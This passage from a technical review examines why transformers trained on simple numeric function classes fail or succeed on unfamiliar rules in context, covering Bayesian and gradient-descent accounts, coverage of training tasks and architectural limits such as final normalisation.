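The evidence for the successes is stronger than the evidence for the main failures. Yadlowsky and colleagues report average errors over many prompts for the choice between trained classes, but for sums and rare frequencies they show plots of the models' predictions on individual prompts. The failures are easy to see in these plots, but the plots don't show how often the models fail or how much combining a line with a cosine increases the average error. They also cover only functions of a single number, not functions of higher-dimensional inputs.

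A more common objection is that the study used small models and no text. The researchers describe their largest transformer as "of GPT-2 scale", but the smallest version of GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters, and GPT-3 had about 18,000 times as many. The study found that larger models were generally better at choosing between the classes they were trained on, but it did not test whether size helps with sums or rare frequencies.

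The transformer in this study trained without text, on at most two function classes, and none of its training prompts required it to combine them. Text from the web describes a huge range of tasks, including many that combine simpler ones. A language model may therefore have trained on combining tasks, and a prompt that seems new to its user may resemble something in its training data. The experiments with lines and cosines can't show how often either is true.

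The researchers also tried a setup closer to a language model. Their transformer had taken in numbers directly, whereas a language model processes tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. So they divided the numbers into ranges, gave each range its own token, and trained a model on the one-dimensional tasks with cross-entropy loss. The loss barely fell, even after very long training, so they could not test whether such a model handles new rules differently. They add that it is less clear how to define a function class, a training mixture or a weighted sum of tasks in natural language.

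These objections limit how widely the result applies, but they don't undermine it within its own setting. A transformer can choose almost perfectly between two kinds of rule and still be unable to combine them, so skill at choosing between familiar tasks is not by itself evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar one. That inference would be just as weak for a language model, but finding out whether language models fail on unfamiliar rules requires testing them directly.

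### The reaction in November 2023

The preprint appeared at the start of November 2023 and soon drew attention well beyond research on in-context learning. Business Insider called it an apparent "major blow" to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that can do anything humans can. Basic Thinking's *Artificial intelligence is not intelligent at all say researchers* went further in its headline. AIPressRoom's *Google AI Researchers Found Something Their Bosses Might Not Be Happy About* wrongly described the study as centred on OpenAI's GPT-2, and extended its findings to the AI models of the time.

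Researchers disagreed about what the study added. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out that it "isn't even about LLMs" (large language models), but he welcomed its effect because he thought it had led many people to accept that language models have limits. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Business Insider that people should not get carried away about imminent AGI. He also wrote that transformers were clearly not the road to human-level intelligence, a much broader claim than experiments with lines and cosines can support.

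Jim Fan, a scientist at the chip company Nvidia, asked why anyone was surprised. He considers it a basic principle of machine learning that training data must cover the situations in which a model will be used, and he thinks language models work well because their training text covers almost all the tasks people care about. His view fits the study's results, but the study can't confirm his explanation for language models because it did not examine which tasks their training text covers. Sharon Zhou, head of the AI company Lamini, was untroubled by the finding because developers can train a model further when it needs to learn something new.

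The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Discourse Deranged*, a podcast episode from the same period, disputed the claim that language models can't generalise. Its outline includes the point that few humans can extrapolate beyond their own training data. It also lists a finding that noise allowed generalisation in a reproduction of the study. This is hard to reconcile with Yadlowsky and colleagues' statement that label noise barely changed their results, but a line in an episode outline is too little evidence to overturn that statement.

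The researchers' own framing may have contributed to the confusion. The preprint's abstract opens with large language models and ends with a suggestion about "high-capacity sequence models", although the experiments used a small transformer trained on numbers. The abstract also mentions failures on "even simple extrapolation tasks", a phrase that Business Insider and AIPressRoom both quoted.

The study's two versions also differ in emphasis. The preprint's title reports a narrow positive result, and its abstract describes near-optimal selection between trained classes before the failures. The researchers presented a second version, *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023), at a workshop on distribution shifts at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. They left selection between classes out of that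 version's abstract and gave most of the space to failures outside the training data. The companion paper on task mixtures, presented at the same workshop, covered selection instead.

In the workshop abstract, Yadlowsky and colleagues acknowledge that the models do well on new functions from a trained class, and they drop the phrase about simple extrapolation. Both versions end with almost the same conclusion, that in-context learning "may be more closely tied" to the coverage of the training data than to inductive biases that would let a model generalise beyond it. Much of the press coverage left out the "may" and the evidence that the model could select between the classes it was trained on.

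## What does a transformer compute when no rule from training fits?

Yadlowsky and colleagues showed that a model trained on lines and cosines could not fit their sum, but they did not explain what it computed instead. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model picks the function class from training that best fits the prompt, then finds a good function within that class. The model therefore responds to an unfamiliar rule as if a similar, familiar one applied.

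### Testing a model on the wrong function class

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch in Garg and colleagues' setting, with noiseless labels and inputs of 20 standard Gaussian numbers. They trained separate models on linear rules (y = w·x), quadratic rules (y = w·x², where x² squares each entry of x) and two-layer ReLU networks. They then tested every model on all three classes, with up to 100 in-context examples.

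For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model of each class to the examples in the test prompt, using 1,000 steps of gradient descent. For the linear class, this was a single linear layer. Each transformer had almost no error on the class it was trained on. On other classes, its error approached that of the ordinary model of that same training class as the prompt grew. For instance, the transformer trained on linear rules ended up about as wrong on quadratic labels as a linear layer fitted to those labels.

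That is very wrong, since the best linear fit to these labels always outputs 0. The best quadratic fit to linear labels also always outputs 0. ReLU networks are closer to linear rules. The ReLU of z equals z/2 + |z|/2, and a linear function can reproduce the z/2 part, which accounts for half of the average squared label.

The match in long prompts is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a model that predicted 0 for anything unfamiliar would match just as well on quadratic labels. The errors in shorter prompts are more informative. On unfamiliar classes, the errors of the linear and quadratic models peaked at 20 examples, the number of coefficients in their rules, and then fell. Least squares produces the same pattern, known as double descent. With 20 examples, exactly one linear function fits all the labels, and it may need extreme coefficients.

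For example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁² + x₂², and the examples are (1, 0) → 1 and (2, 0.1) → 4.01. The only linear rule that fits both is y = x₁ + 20.1x₂. For the query (0, 1), it predicts 20.1, but the right answer is 1. More examples would rule out such a large coefficient.

Neural networks can also show double descent, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling this curve unique to linear regression. Still, a model that answered 0 would have no peak, and a peak at exactly 20 is hard to explain unless the model is fitting 20 coefficients to the prompt.

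### Training on several classes at once

Wang and colleagues also trained one model on all three classes and tested it on four new classes: square-root, cubic and linear-plus-quadratic rules, and networks with a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) instead of the ReLU. On each new class, its error was close to that of the best single-class model.

For two of these tests, we can calculate how well the simpler trained classes could do. The table gives the share of the average squared label that the best fit leaves unexplained, even with unlimited examples.

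| Test rule | Best linear fit | Best quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|
| y = w·x³ | 40% | 100% |
| y = w₁·x² + w₂·x | 75% | 25% |

If a model could choose only between linear and quadratic functions and chose by fit, it should treat cubic prompts as linear and linear-plus-quadratic prompts as quadratic. ReLU networks can approximate both rules, but they need many examples to do it well.

The linear-plus-quadratic test closely resembles the test on the sum of a line and a cosine. The mixed model had trained on linear and quadratic functions, but never on both in the same prompt. If it had combined them, 40 noiseless examples would have been enough to determine all 40 coefficients. Instead, its error stayed close to that of the best single-class model. This result extends Yadlowsky and colleagues' finding to average errors and to inputs with 20 entries.

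The square-root test is harder to interpret because its definition takes square roots of Gaussian inputs, half of which are negative, without specifying how to handle the negative ones.

### How labels change the odds

To explain the selection, Wang and colleagues use a model of training data from *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024). In this model, the training rules are linear and come in groups, such as one cluster of slopes near 1 and another near −1. The ideal predictor for such data follows Bayes' rule. It first weights each group by how common it was in training, then updates the weights using the prompt and averages the groups' predictions with these weights.

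In the simplest case, each group contains a single rule. Suppose that training held only y = x and y = −x, equally often, with label noise of variance 1. The test prompt follows y = 0.5x:

```
1 → 0.5
2 → 1
3 → 1.5
4 →
```

The rule y = x has squared errors of 0.25, 1 and 2.25 on the three examples, or 3.5 in total. The total for y = −x is 31.5. Bayes' rule converts the difference into odds of

exp((31.5 − 3.5) / 2) = e¹⁴

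or about 1.2 million to 1 in favour of y = x. The prediction for the query is therefore almost exactly 4, when the right answer is 2.

More examples increase the probability that the predictor assigns to the wrong rule. With inputs from 1 to 10, the odds for y = x rise to e³⁸⁵, even though that rule's total squared error is now about 96, whereas noise alone would produce about 10. Bayes' rule only compares the rules seen in training with one another, so the most probable rule can still fit the examples badly.

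The outcome changes if the training slopes varied. With one coefficient per rule, the estimate of the slope within a group is

s + (c − s) / (1 + v·Σxᵢ²)

where s is the slope in the prompt, c is the centre of the group, and v is the variance of slopes within the group divided by the noise variance. If the training slopes varied around 1 with a variance of 0.1, the estimate moves towards 0.5 as examples accumulate.

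| Inputs in the prompt | Estimate if training held only slopes 1 and −1 | Estimate if training slopes varied around 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Lin and Lee call the choice between groups "task retrieval" and movement within a group "task learning". When the groups are narrow, the model's predictions depend mostly on retrieval in short prompts and mostly on learning in long ones.

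In the varied case, a slope of 0.5 is only 1.6 standard deviations from the centre of the group, so it is unusual but not new. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves more generally that if training gave the true task a positive probability, the ideal predictor's weight concentrates around that task as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the training distribution. But even with varied slopes in training, this predictor would still settle on a straight line if the labels came from y = x².

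### How inputs change the odds

In Lin and Lee's full model, each group also has its own typical inputs, so the inputs in a prompt are evidence about its rule. For two narrow groups, A and B, that were equally common in training, the logarithm of the odds for A is

(E_B − E_A) / (2σ_y²) + (D_B − D_A) / (2σ_x²)

Here E is the total squared error of a group's rule on the examples, and D is the total squared distance of the prompt's inputs, including the query, from the group's average input. The label noise has variance σ_y², and the inputs in a prompt have variance σ_x².

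The input term can outweigh the label term. Suppose that in training, rules near y = x came with inputs around 1 and rules near y = −x came with inputs around −1. The noise variance is 4 and the input variance is 1, as in one of Lin and Lee's cases. A prompt then shows the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the labels 0, −1 and −2, followed by a query of 1. The labels fit y = −x exactly and alone would favour that rule by about 12 to 1. But the inputs look more like those that came with y = x in training, which shifts the odds to about 245 to 1 in favour of y = x. The prediction is therefore 0.99, although the right answer is −1.

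When the groups are narrow, more examples of this kind increase the error. On average, each example's input adds 2 to the log odds for y = x, while its label subtracts only 1. If the groups have some width, the error rises at first, then falls as the estimate eventually moves to the right slope. Lin and Lee call this pattern "early ascent". They also observed it in transformers trained on two other tasks, one with small nonlinear networks as rules and one with discrete tokens.

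When training ties certain inputs to certain rules, even an ideal predictor can go wrong on a new combination of the two. This differs from the input shifts considered earlier, which an ideal predictor would have handled correctly.

Wang and colleagues take their Lemma 5.2, on the effect of the inputs, from Lin and Lee. Their own Theorem 5.3, on the effect of the labels, states that a trained rule gains weight relative to another if it has the lower squared error on the prompt. The published proof assumes that the matrix xxᵀ for each input has no eigenvalue below 1, which is impossible when an input has more than one entry, because the smallest eigenvalue is then 0. The theorem still holds without this assumption, because the proof also assumes that the prompt's inputs are spread equally in all directions, and the result then follows directly from Bayes' rule. When the inputs are spread unevenly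 and the groups are wide, the group whose central rule has the lower error doesn't always gain weight.

Wang and colleagues checked both effects numerically with four groups of linear rules and test labels from a ReLU network. The weights moved as predicted, but the researchers computed them from Lin and Lee's formula instead of measuring them in a trained transformer, so the checks illustrate the theory without testing whether transformers follow it. In the check on inputs, all four groups had the same central rule, so favouring the wrong group would have done little harm. The early ascent in Lin and Lee's trained transformers is better evidence that misleading inputs matter in practice.

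Lin and Lee suggest that language models can go wrong in a similar way. They gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, then asked "What is the color of banana?" GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question. This fits their explanation, since questions in ordinary text usually come before answers, not translations. But a single response can't establish that the model weighed tasks as their formula describes.

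### Is the wrong answer a failure?

In the two-slope example, the ideal predictor answers 4 because a slope of 0.5 never appeared in its training. Noise also explains the mismatch in the three examples well, since their total squared error of 3.5 is close to the 3 that noise would produce on average. The answer is correct for the training task but is not what the user wanted, and the user can't tell this from the output. More training on the same two slopes wouldn't help the user, because it would only bring a model closer to answering 4.

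The Bayesian defence applies less well to Wang and colleagues' main experiments, which used noiseless labels. In the two-slope example, noise gives every set of labels some probability under y = x, so Bayes' rule always returns an answer. Without noise, no linear rule fits a long quadratic prompt, so every linear rule gives the labels zero probability and Bayes' rule is undefined. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) attributes the model's behaviour on such prompts to its architecture. A transformer that falls back on the best linear fit treats the mismatch as if it were noise, which is sensible, although the training data did not require it.

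### Bayesian inference or gradient descent?

Bayes' rule describes transformers very accurately on prompts from the trained classes. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a transformer on two groups of linear rules with 10 coefficients. The first coefficient was 3 in one group and −3 in the other, and the other nine were drawn from a standard Gaussian. To find the rule the transformer was using, they collected its predictions on 20 inputs and solved for the coefficients. These nearly matched the exact Bayesian answer at every prompt length. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) also found that a transformer closely tracked the Bayesian predictor for a mixture of task families, and that noisier labels made the right family slower to identify.

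Panwar and colleagues argue from their result against the view that a model first recognises the task and then solves it. The Bayesian formula averages the answers from all the groups, so choosing a group and making a prediction are parts of one calculation. Wang and colleagues' description of selection followed by fitting may therefore usefully summarise the model's behaviour without matching its steps.

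Wang and colleagues describe the fitting step as gradient descent, which has some theoretical support. Lin and Lee cite earlier work in which researchers constructed attention layers that perform gradient descent exactly, and in Bordelon and colleagues' model each layer in effect takes one gradient step. But Wang and colleagues' experiments compare only errors. With a long enough prompt, least squares, gradient descent and Bayesian averaging would all come close to the same member of the class, so similar errors can't show which of them the transformer uses.

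The Bayesian account describes the answer and the gradient-descent account describes a way to compute it, so the two are also compatible. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a trained model approximates the outputs of Bayes' rule without explicitly applying it. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) uses the Bayesian account to describe the target of training and the gradient-descent account to describe how a model learns it.

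The two accounts make different predictions when the inputs change scale. An exact Bayesian predictor would still recover a noiseless linear rule from enough examples, while gradient descent with steps tuned to the usual scale would overshoot. Garg and colleagues' transformer had substantial error on tripled inputs, but far less than a single fixed-size gradient step would produce, so it matched neither exact Bayesian prediction nor the simplest form of gradient descent.

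Choosing the wrong class can't explain that error either, because the rules were linear in both training and testing. Nor does it explain the failure that Deng and colleagues found in a single softmax layer, where the inputs changed but the rules did not. Wang and colleagues' account covers one source of error under distribution shift, but a transformer can also fail to carry out the right procedure on unusual inputs.

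Recent papers differ on how closely in-context learning follows Bayesian inference outside the training distribution. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which transformers closely matched Bayesian inference within trained families but departed from it outside them. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes work by Reuter and colleagues in which in-context learners often stayed close to a Bayesian baseline under distribution shift. These findings may concern different degrees of shift. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* describes a guarantee for test distributions within a limited χ² distance of the training prior. This distance is infinite if the test distribution includes rules that had zero probability in training, so the guarantee does not cover such rules.

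### When training stops short of the ideal

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, question whether the ideal predictor accurately describes how real networks behave. They study training on a fixed list of linear rules. As in the two-slope example, the ideal predictor for such data always predicts with a weighted average of the rules on the list. They call this the memorising solution, while the generalising solution is ridge regression, which can fit new rules.

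In their theory, networks learn the simple parts of the memorising solution before the complex ones, and the simple parts alone come close to ridge regression. A partly trained network can therefore handle new linear rules better than a fully trained one. On this view, the network generalises because it underfits the training task.

Turnbull and Simon derived their theory for kernel regression, which does not learn its own features, then tested it on 12-layer transformers trained on 256 linear rules with eight coefficients each. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. Those trained on rules drawn at random from a Gaussian later drifted towards reusing the training rules. When Turnbull and Simon instead chose the 256 rules so that their fourth-order statistics matched those of a Gaussian, the transformer kept handling new rules until the end of training.

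Training on only a few rules can be enough for a network to fit new ones. Turnbull and Simon trained a simpler network, with fixed random features, on four rules with three coefficients each. The rules averaged to zero and varied equally in every direction. The network fitted new rules almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise the four after a billion training prompts. The slopes 1 and −1 have the same properties in one dimension, so a real network trained on them might well give an answer close to 2 in the earlier example, although they did not test that case.

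All of these new rules were linear, like the rules in training. Underfitting can explain how a network fits slopes that were missing from its training list, but not how it could learn a quadratic from linear training. Wang and colleagues found no improvement on quadratics even with a million linear rules in training.

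## Does the limit come from the training data or the architecture?

A transformer may fail on an unfamiliar prompt because its training data had too little variety, or because its architecture prevents it from computing the right answer. More varied training data would fix the first problem but not the second. Experiments support both explanations, but only in models trained on numbers.

### How much of the task space must training cover?

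Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on fixed lists of linear rules drawn from a Gaussian distribution, varying the number of rules, then tested them on new rules from the same distribution. When the list was long enough, the models handled the new rules, and did better on them than the predictor that is optimal for rules on the list. Wang and colleagues put the number of rules needed at about 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ (16,000 to 33,000).

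That experiment sampled its training rules from the whole test distribution. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of rules out of training. They used linear rules with 10 coefficients whose squares add up to 1, so each rule is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They chose one point as the pole and trained only on rules within a given angle of it. A limit of 90° covers half of the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

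The experiment used 12 models, each trained on rules within a set angle of the sphere's pole. This limit ranged from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. Each model was a 10-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained on about 7.4 million prompts of 50 examples. The tests used rules from narrow bands at every distance from the pole. Below a limit of about 120°, the models did well on new rules inside the training region and worse outside it. From about 120° upwards, the error was low across the whole sphere, even for rules 55° away from the nearest one in training.

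A limit of 120° leaves out less than it seems to, because most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator.

| Largest angle in training | Share of the sphere covered |
|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% |
| 90° | 50% |
| 105° | 78% |
| 120° | 94% |
| 135° | 99.3% |

The general solution therefore appeared only once all but about 6% of the possible rules were covered. However, the share covered does not seem to set the threshold, because the change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, where a limit of 120° covers only 75% of the sphere. It also came at the same angle in models with 2, 3 and 10 layers.

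Other conditions did move the threshold. It rose to about 135° when the labels had noise of variance 0.25, and also when they were two classes instead of numbers. For ReLU networks with 12 parameters, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers sampled the parameters.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training rules from 4 to 2,048, for 480 models in total. Models trained on few rules spread over a wide region failed even on new rules from that region. Those trained on many rules from a narrow region worked only within it. Models handled the whole sphere only when they were trained on many widely spread rules.

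Inside their training region, the specialised models beat least squares on prompts with few examples, because training had already narrowed down roughly where the rule lies, which made up for the missing data. A larger region narrows down the rule less, so this advantage shrinks as the region grows.

The researchers report some generalisation well before the threshold, starting at a limit of 45°. Their benchmark was the training rule closest to the test rule, which is the best choice for an ideal predictor confined to the training region. That benchmark is easy to beat on the far side of the sphere. With a limit of 45°, the closest training rule is 130° away from a test rule at 175° and has an error of 3.3, whereas always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. The low errors above 120° are much better evidence of generalisation.

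The threshold is also evidence about the architecture. Reversing the sign of every label in a prompt reverses the sign of the rule. If a model always reversed its prediction to match, training on half of the sphere would be enough, because that half contains every rule or its reverse. The transformers needed more than half, so they evidently did not learn this symmetry exactly from the data.

### Can a model combine directions it saw separately?

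In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive a condition under which a model can handle rules that had zero probability in training. They study a single layer of linear attention and restrict the rules to subspaces, each made up of all combinations of r fixed directions.

In the simplest case, each subspace has one direction and inputs have two entries. One model trains only on rules of the form y = a·x₁. A second model trains on a union of two subspaces, so half of its prompts follow y = a·x₁ and the other half follow y = b·x₂. Neither model sees a rule that uses both entries. The test rules are multiples of

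y = cos θ · x₁ + sin θ · x₂

where θ is the angle between the test rule and the first subspace.

In a long prompt of standard Gaussian inputs, the average of yᵢxᵢ gives the rule's coefficients, which the layer multiplies by its fixed matrix. If every training rule used only x₁, the best matrix keeps the first coefficient and discards the second, because any nonzero estimate of the second during training would be noise. For a rule rotated by θ, the model then predicts cos θ · x₁, and the missing part accounts for sin²θ of the average squared label, which is 25% at 30°, 50% at 45° and 100% at 90°.

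After training on the union, the best matrix keeps both coefficients, because each of them was useful in half of the prompts. The error then no longer depends on θ. If training and test prompts both have n examples, Kwon and colleagues' theorem implies an error of at most

c / (n + c), where c = 2r + 2σ² + 1

as a share of the error from always answering 0, with σ² the variance of the label noise. For one direction per subspace and no noise, c is 3, so about 300 examples reduce the error to 1%.

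The same pattern appeared in GPT-2-style transformers. Models trained on two subspaces of linear rules had almost no error at any angle once the prompt was long enough. Another model, trained on prompts that each used a multiple of just one of cos(πx), cos(2πx) and cos(3πx), predicted mixtures of the three almost perfectly. A model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) did worse the further the test rule moved away from cos(πx).

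These results seem to contradict those of Yadlowsky and colleagues, whose transformer could not fit the sum of a line and a cosine. One difference is that Kwon and colleagues used cosines with fixed frequencies, so a mixture of them is linear in three known quantities and only the three coefficients are unknown. Yadlowsky and colleagues allowed any frequency, so their cosines can't all be written as combinations of a few fixed functions.

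That difference can't explain every failure to combine. Wang and colleagues' linear-plus-quadratic rules are also linear in a fixed list of quantities (the entries of x and their squares), but their model still did not combine the linear and quadratic parts.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, by Naim, Bolte and Asher, reports partial generalization. They trained a 12-layer transformer on constants, y = a, and on lines through the origin, y = bx, then tested it on their sums, y = a + bx. Its squared error was 0.11, compared with 0.44 for always predicting 0 and 0.000009 for a transformer trained on the sums themselves. Training on lines that combined the two in several fixed proportions, such as equal parts of each, reduced the error to 0.01.

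The theorem relies on a linear layer's inability to identify which subspace a prompt's rule belongs to, so it may not apply to full transformers. With one fixed matrix, the layer has to keep all the directions. A full transformer can identify the subspace, and using only that one reduces its training error when prompts are short or noisy. Kwon and colleagues' linear model therefore generalises because it is too simple to specialise, much as Turnbull and Simon's networks generalised because they had not fully fitted their training task.

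Goddard and colleagues' results support this reading. Even the rules within 15° of the pole point slightly in all ten directions, so together they span the whole space. A linear layer trained on long enough prompts would therefore handle every rule on the sphere, but the full transformers did not. Covering every direction is evidently not always enough for a full transformer. Leaving directions out also seems to hurt performance. Goddard and colleagues cite Hill and colleagues (2025), whose transformers failed on linear rules at right angles to the training rules.

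### Training on more varied inputs and larger numbers

Varied data also helps with input shift. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, trained transformers to predict a label and the uncertainty of that prediction. For each training prompt, they drew a separate variance for each of the eight input entries, uniformly between 0 and 2. They then tested the model on four kinds of input that differ clearly from the training inputs.

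| Test | Variances of the eight entries |
|---|---|
| Large | All 4 |
| Decreasing | 8, 4, 2.7, 2, 1.6, 1.3, 1.1, 1 |
| Shrinking | 8, 2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Rotated | As for decreasing, but along randomly rotated axes |

Every test includes at least one variance above the training range, and the entries of the rotated inputs are also correlated in ways that never occurred in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the procedure was effective. Their result fits the earlier finding that GPT-2-style models gain from random covariances in training, whereas a single linear layer can't.

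A separate test changed the noise level but not the inputs. The noise level averaged about 1 in training and was about 0.5, 2 or 4 in the test. An ideal Bayesian predictor corrected its estimate of the noise as it saw more examples, even at a level of 4. The transformers' estimates differed from the Bayesian ones, but the gap was smaller for a model trained on 65,536 tasks than for one trained on 4,096.

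Goddard and colleagues also looked for a threshold in the inputs. They drew the rules from the whole sphere, restricted the inputs to part of it, and saw a noisier transition at about 105°. They suggest that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's transformers may have failed under shifted inputs because their training inputs were too uniform. This is plausible, but Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's shifted inputs were at least twice as long as typical training inputs. Goddard and colleagues' restricted inputs all had the same length, so their experiment tested only a change in direction.

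Naim and colleagues trained the same transformer on lines y = a + bx, drawing the inputs and coefficients from ranges of different widths. They always tested it on inputs between −1 and 1, with coefficients from ranges up to ten times that wide.

| Training range | Error, coefficients up to 1 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
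| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Always answering 0 | 0.44 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

Raising the maximum training coefficient from 1 to 5 reduced the error on prompts with coefficients up to 5 by a factor of more than 100. The architecture was the same, so it can't have made those prompts impossible. But accuracy on small coefficients fell. On prompts with coefficients below 1, the model trained on coefficients up to 10 had 29% of the error it would have had by always answering 0.

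Training on a wider range also seems to have moved the point of failure without removing it. At twice their own training ranges, the first model's error was about 2% of the error from always answering 0, and the second model's was about 4%. A fourth model, trained on the range from −100 to 100, had errors above 2,000 in every test. Its training labels could reach about 10,000, which makes training much harder, so Naim and colleagues do not count this failure as evidence against the architecture.

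### New members of a class and new classes

Almost all of these gains are on new rules from a class that the model trained on. Goddard and colleagues' missing rules were linear, as were Liu and colleagues' rules. Wang and colleagues tested whether diversity within a class helps with other classes. They trained models on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million linear rules, then tested them on quadratic rules and ReLU networks. Training on more rules did not reduce the error, even though a million is at least 30 times the threshold they attribute to Raventós and colleagues.

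This result does not refute the earlier finding, although Wang and colleagues say it does, because the two experiments address different questions. Raventós and colleagues found that training on many linear rules helps a model learn other linear rules. A million linear rules provide no more evidence about quadratics than a thousand do. A model could predict quadratics better only by fitting nonlinear functions, and its training did not reward that.

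The boundary between a new member and a new class depends partly on how we describe the rules. A mixture of Kwon and colleagues' cosines is a new class if we describe the training rules as three separate families, but a new member if we describe them as linear rules in three quantities. It is more useful to ask whether the procedure that solves the training prompts would also solve the new one. Least squares on the right quantities fits both a single cosine and a mixture, so a model that learned to use it could solve both. A procedure limited to linear functions of x cannot fit a quadratic.

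Training on several classes doesn't necessarily teach a model the wider family either. Naim and colleagues trained transformers on polynomials of selected degrees, such as 1, 3 and 5. These models did better on some of the skipped degrees when coefficients were larger than in training, but degrees above the highest trained degree remained difficult. The models trained on one degree at a time and partly forgot earlier ones, so the experiment can't show what training on a mixture would achieve.

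### A hard limit on the output

The architectural explanation has the advantage that part of it is proven. Many transformers normalise their internal representation just before converting it into a prediction. Naim and colleagues prove that this final normalisation puts a hard limit on the size of the output, whatever the training data.

The representation of the query is a list of d numbers. The normalisation subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, so the length of the resulting list is at most √d. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight γ and adds a learned offset β. The length is now at most

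max|γ| · √d + |β|

After training, γ, β and the function that turns the list into a prediction are fixed. No prompt can produce a prediction above some constant B. If B is 10 and the rule is y = 2x, the model is wrong for every input above 5, however many examples the prompt contains.

Normalisation inside the network does not have this effect, because each layer normalises its input but adds its output to a running total, which can keep growing. Only the final normalisation applies to the total itself.

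If this limit were the whole problem, a model without it should compute the right answer. Naim and colleagues first removed the final normalisation from a trained model. The error on ordinary prompts jumped to 434, which is hard to interpret because the rest of the model had adapted to normalised values. They then trained a new model without that normalisation from the start and tried two quite different designs. All the models in the table were trained on lines with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1.

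| Model | Error, coefficients up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Transformer without final normalisation | 0.0000044 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 35.98 |
| Set-based network | 0.00007 | 0.26 | 2.27 | 41.92 |
| Transformer with built-in ridge regression | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.08 |

The transformer without final normalisation can produce outputs of any size, but its errors rose in almost the same way. Final normalisation limits the size of outputs, which guarantees failure on large enough numbers, but something else causes the errors at moderate ones. Enlarging the normalised range by fixing γ at 2 during training did not help either.

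Naim and colleagues then multiplied all the labels in a prompt by the same factor, which multiplies the least-squares prediction by that factor too. Both transformers' predictions grew much more slowly than the labels, with or without final normalisation, so neither had learned a regression method that works at every scale. Rescaling each prompt's labels to a standard size, then scaling the prediction back, reduced the error for very large coefficients but raised it on ordinary prompts from 0.000009 to 0.10.

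Transformers can also fail on inputs no larger in magnitude than those they were trained on. One trained on inputs between 0 and 1 failed on inputs between −1 and 0. Missing training data explains this failure more easily than a limit on the output does.

The severity of the failure also differs between studies that use nearly the same network. Naim and colleagues built on Garg and colleagues' code and used the same number of layers and attention heads. When coefficients tripled, Naim and colleagues' model had about 15% of the error it would have had by always answering 0, whereas Garg and colleagues' model had an error of only 0.028. The tasks differ in the number of inputs and the distribution of coefficients, among other things, but the network's basic design can't explain the gap.

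### Does attention ignore most of the prompt?

Naim and colleagues' second proposed bottleneck is attention. If the highest score at the query exceeds every other score by at least Δ, softmax attention gives its position a weight of at least

1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

where n is the number of positions. With 81 positions and a gap of 8, this is 97%. Almost nothing from the other positions then reaches the query in that step.

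The effective number of positions that receive attention is the inverse of the sum of the squared attention weights. It equals n if all n positions have the same weight and 1 if a single position has all of it. In the experiment, the examples stayed in the training range while the query was drawn from wider and wider ranges. When the query could be up to nine times as large as in training, the first-layer average fell to about 1.8 positions.

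This measurement doesn't explain the errors in the table above, which come from larger coefficients with queries of ordinary size. It doesn't show that attention also narrows in those cases. Naim and colleagues also tried to reverse the narrowing, and their results are evidence against it as the main cause. Spreading attention evenly in a trained model increased the error for coefficients up to 10 from 27 to 41. A model trained with flatter attention from the start had an error of 30, and linear attention failed too.

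The set-based network in the table provides stronger evidence because its error grew faster than the transformer's, even though it has neither attention nor final normalisation. Both proposed mechanisms may add to a transformer's errors, but a network can fail in the same way without either.

A mathematical result about very large queries supports the attention account more directly. For one attention layer without normalisation or information about position, Naim and colleagues prove that the output approaches

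x · a + b

as the query x grows. The examples affect b, but a depends only on the model's weights and the number of examples. The right answer for a line needs a slope that comes from the examples, so this layer can't supply it for large x. Further layers could in principle make up for this, but the result shows why an attention layer has no natural tendency to extend a line beyond the range of its examples.

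The last model in the table is the best evidence that architecture matters, because it was trained on the same data as the models that failed. Its transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features. A ridge regression, solved in closed form, then fits the labels from those features. Multiplying the labels by any factor multiplies the prediction by the same factor, so across the whole range the error stays at about 0.2% of the error from always predicting 0.

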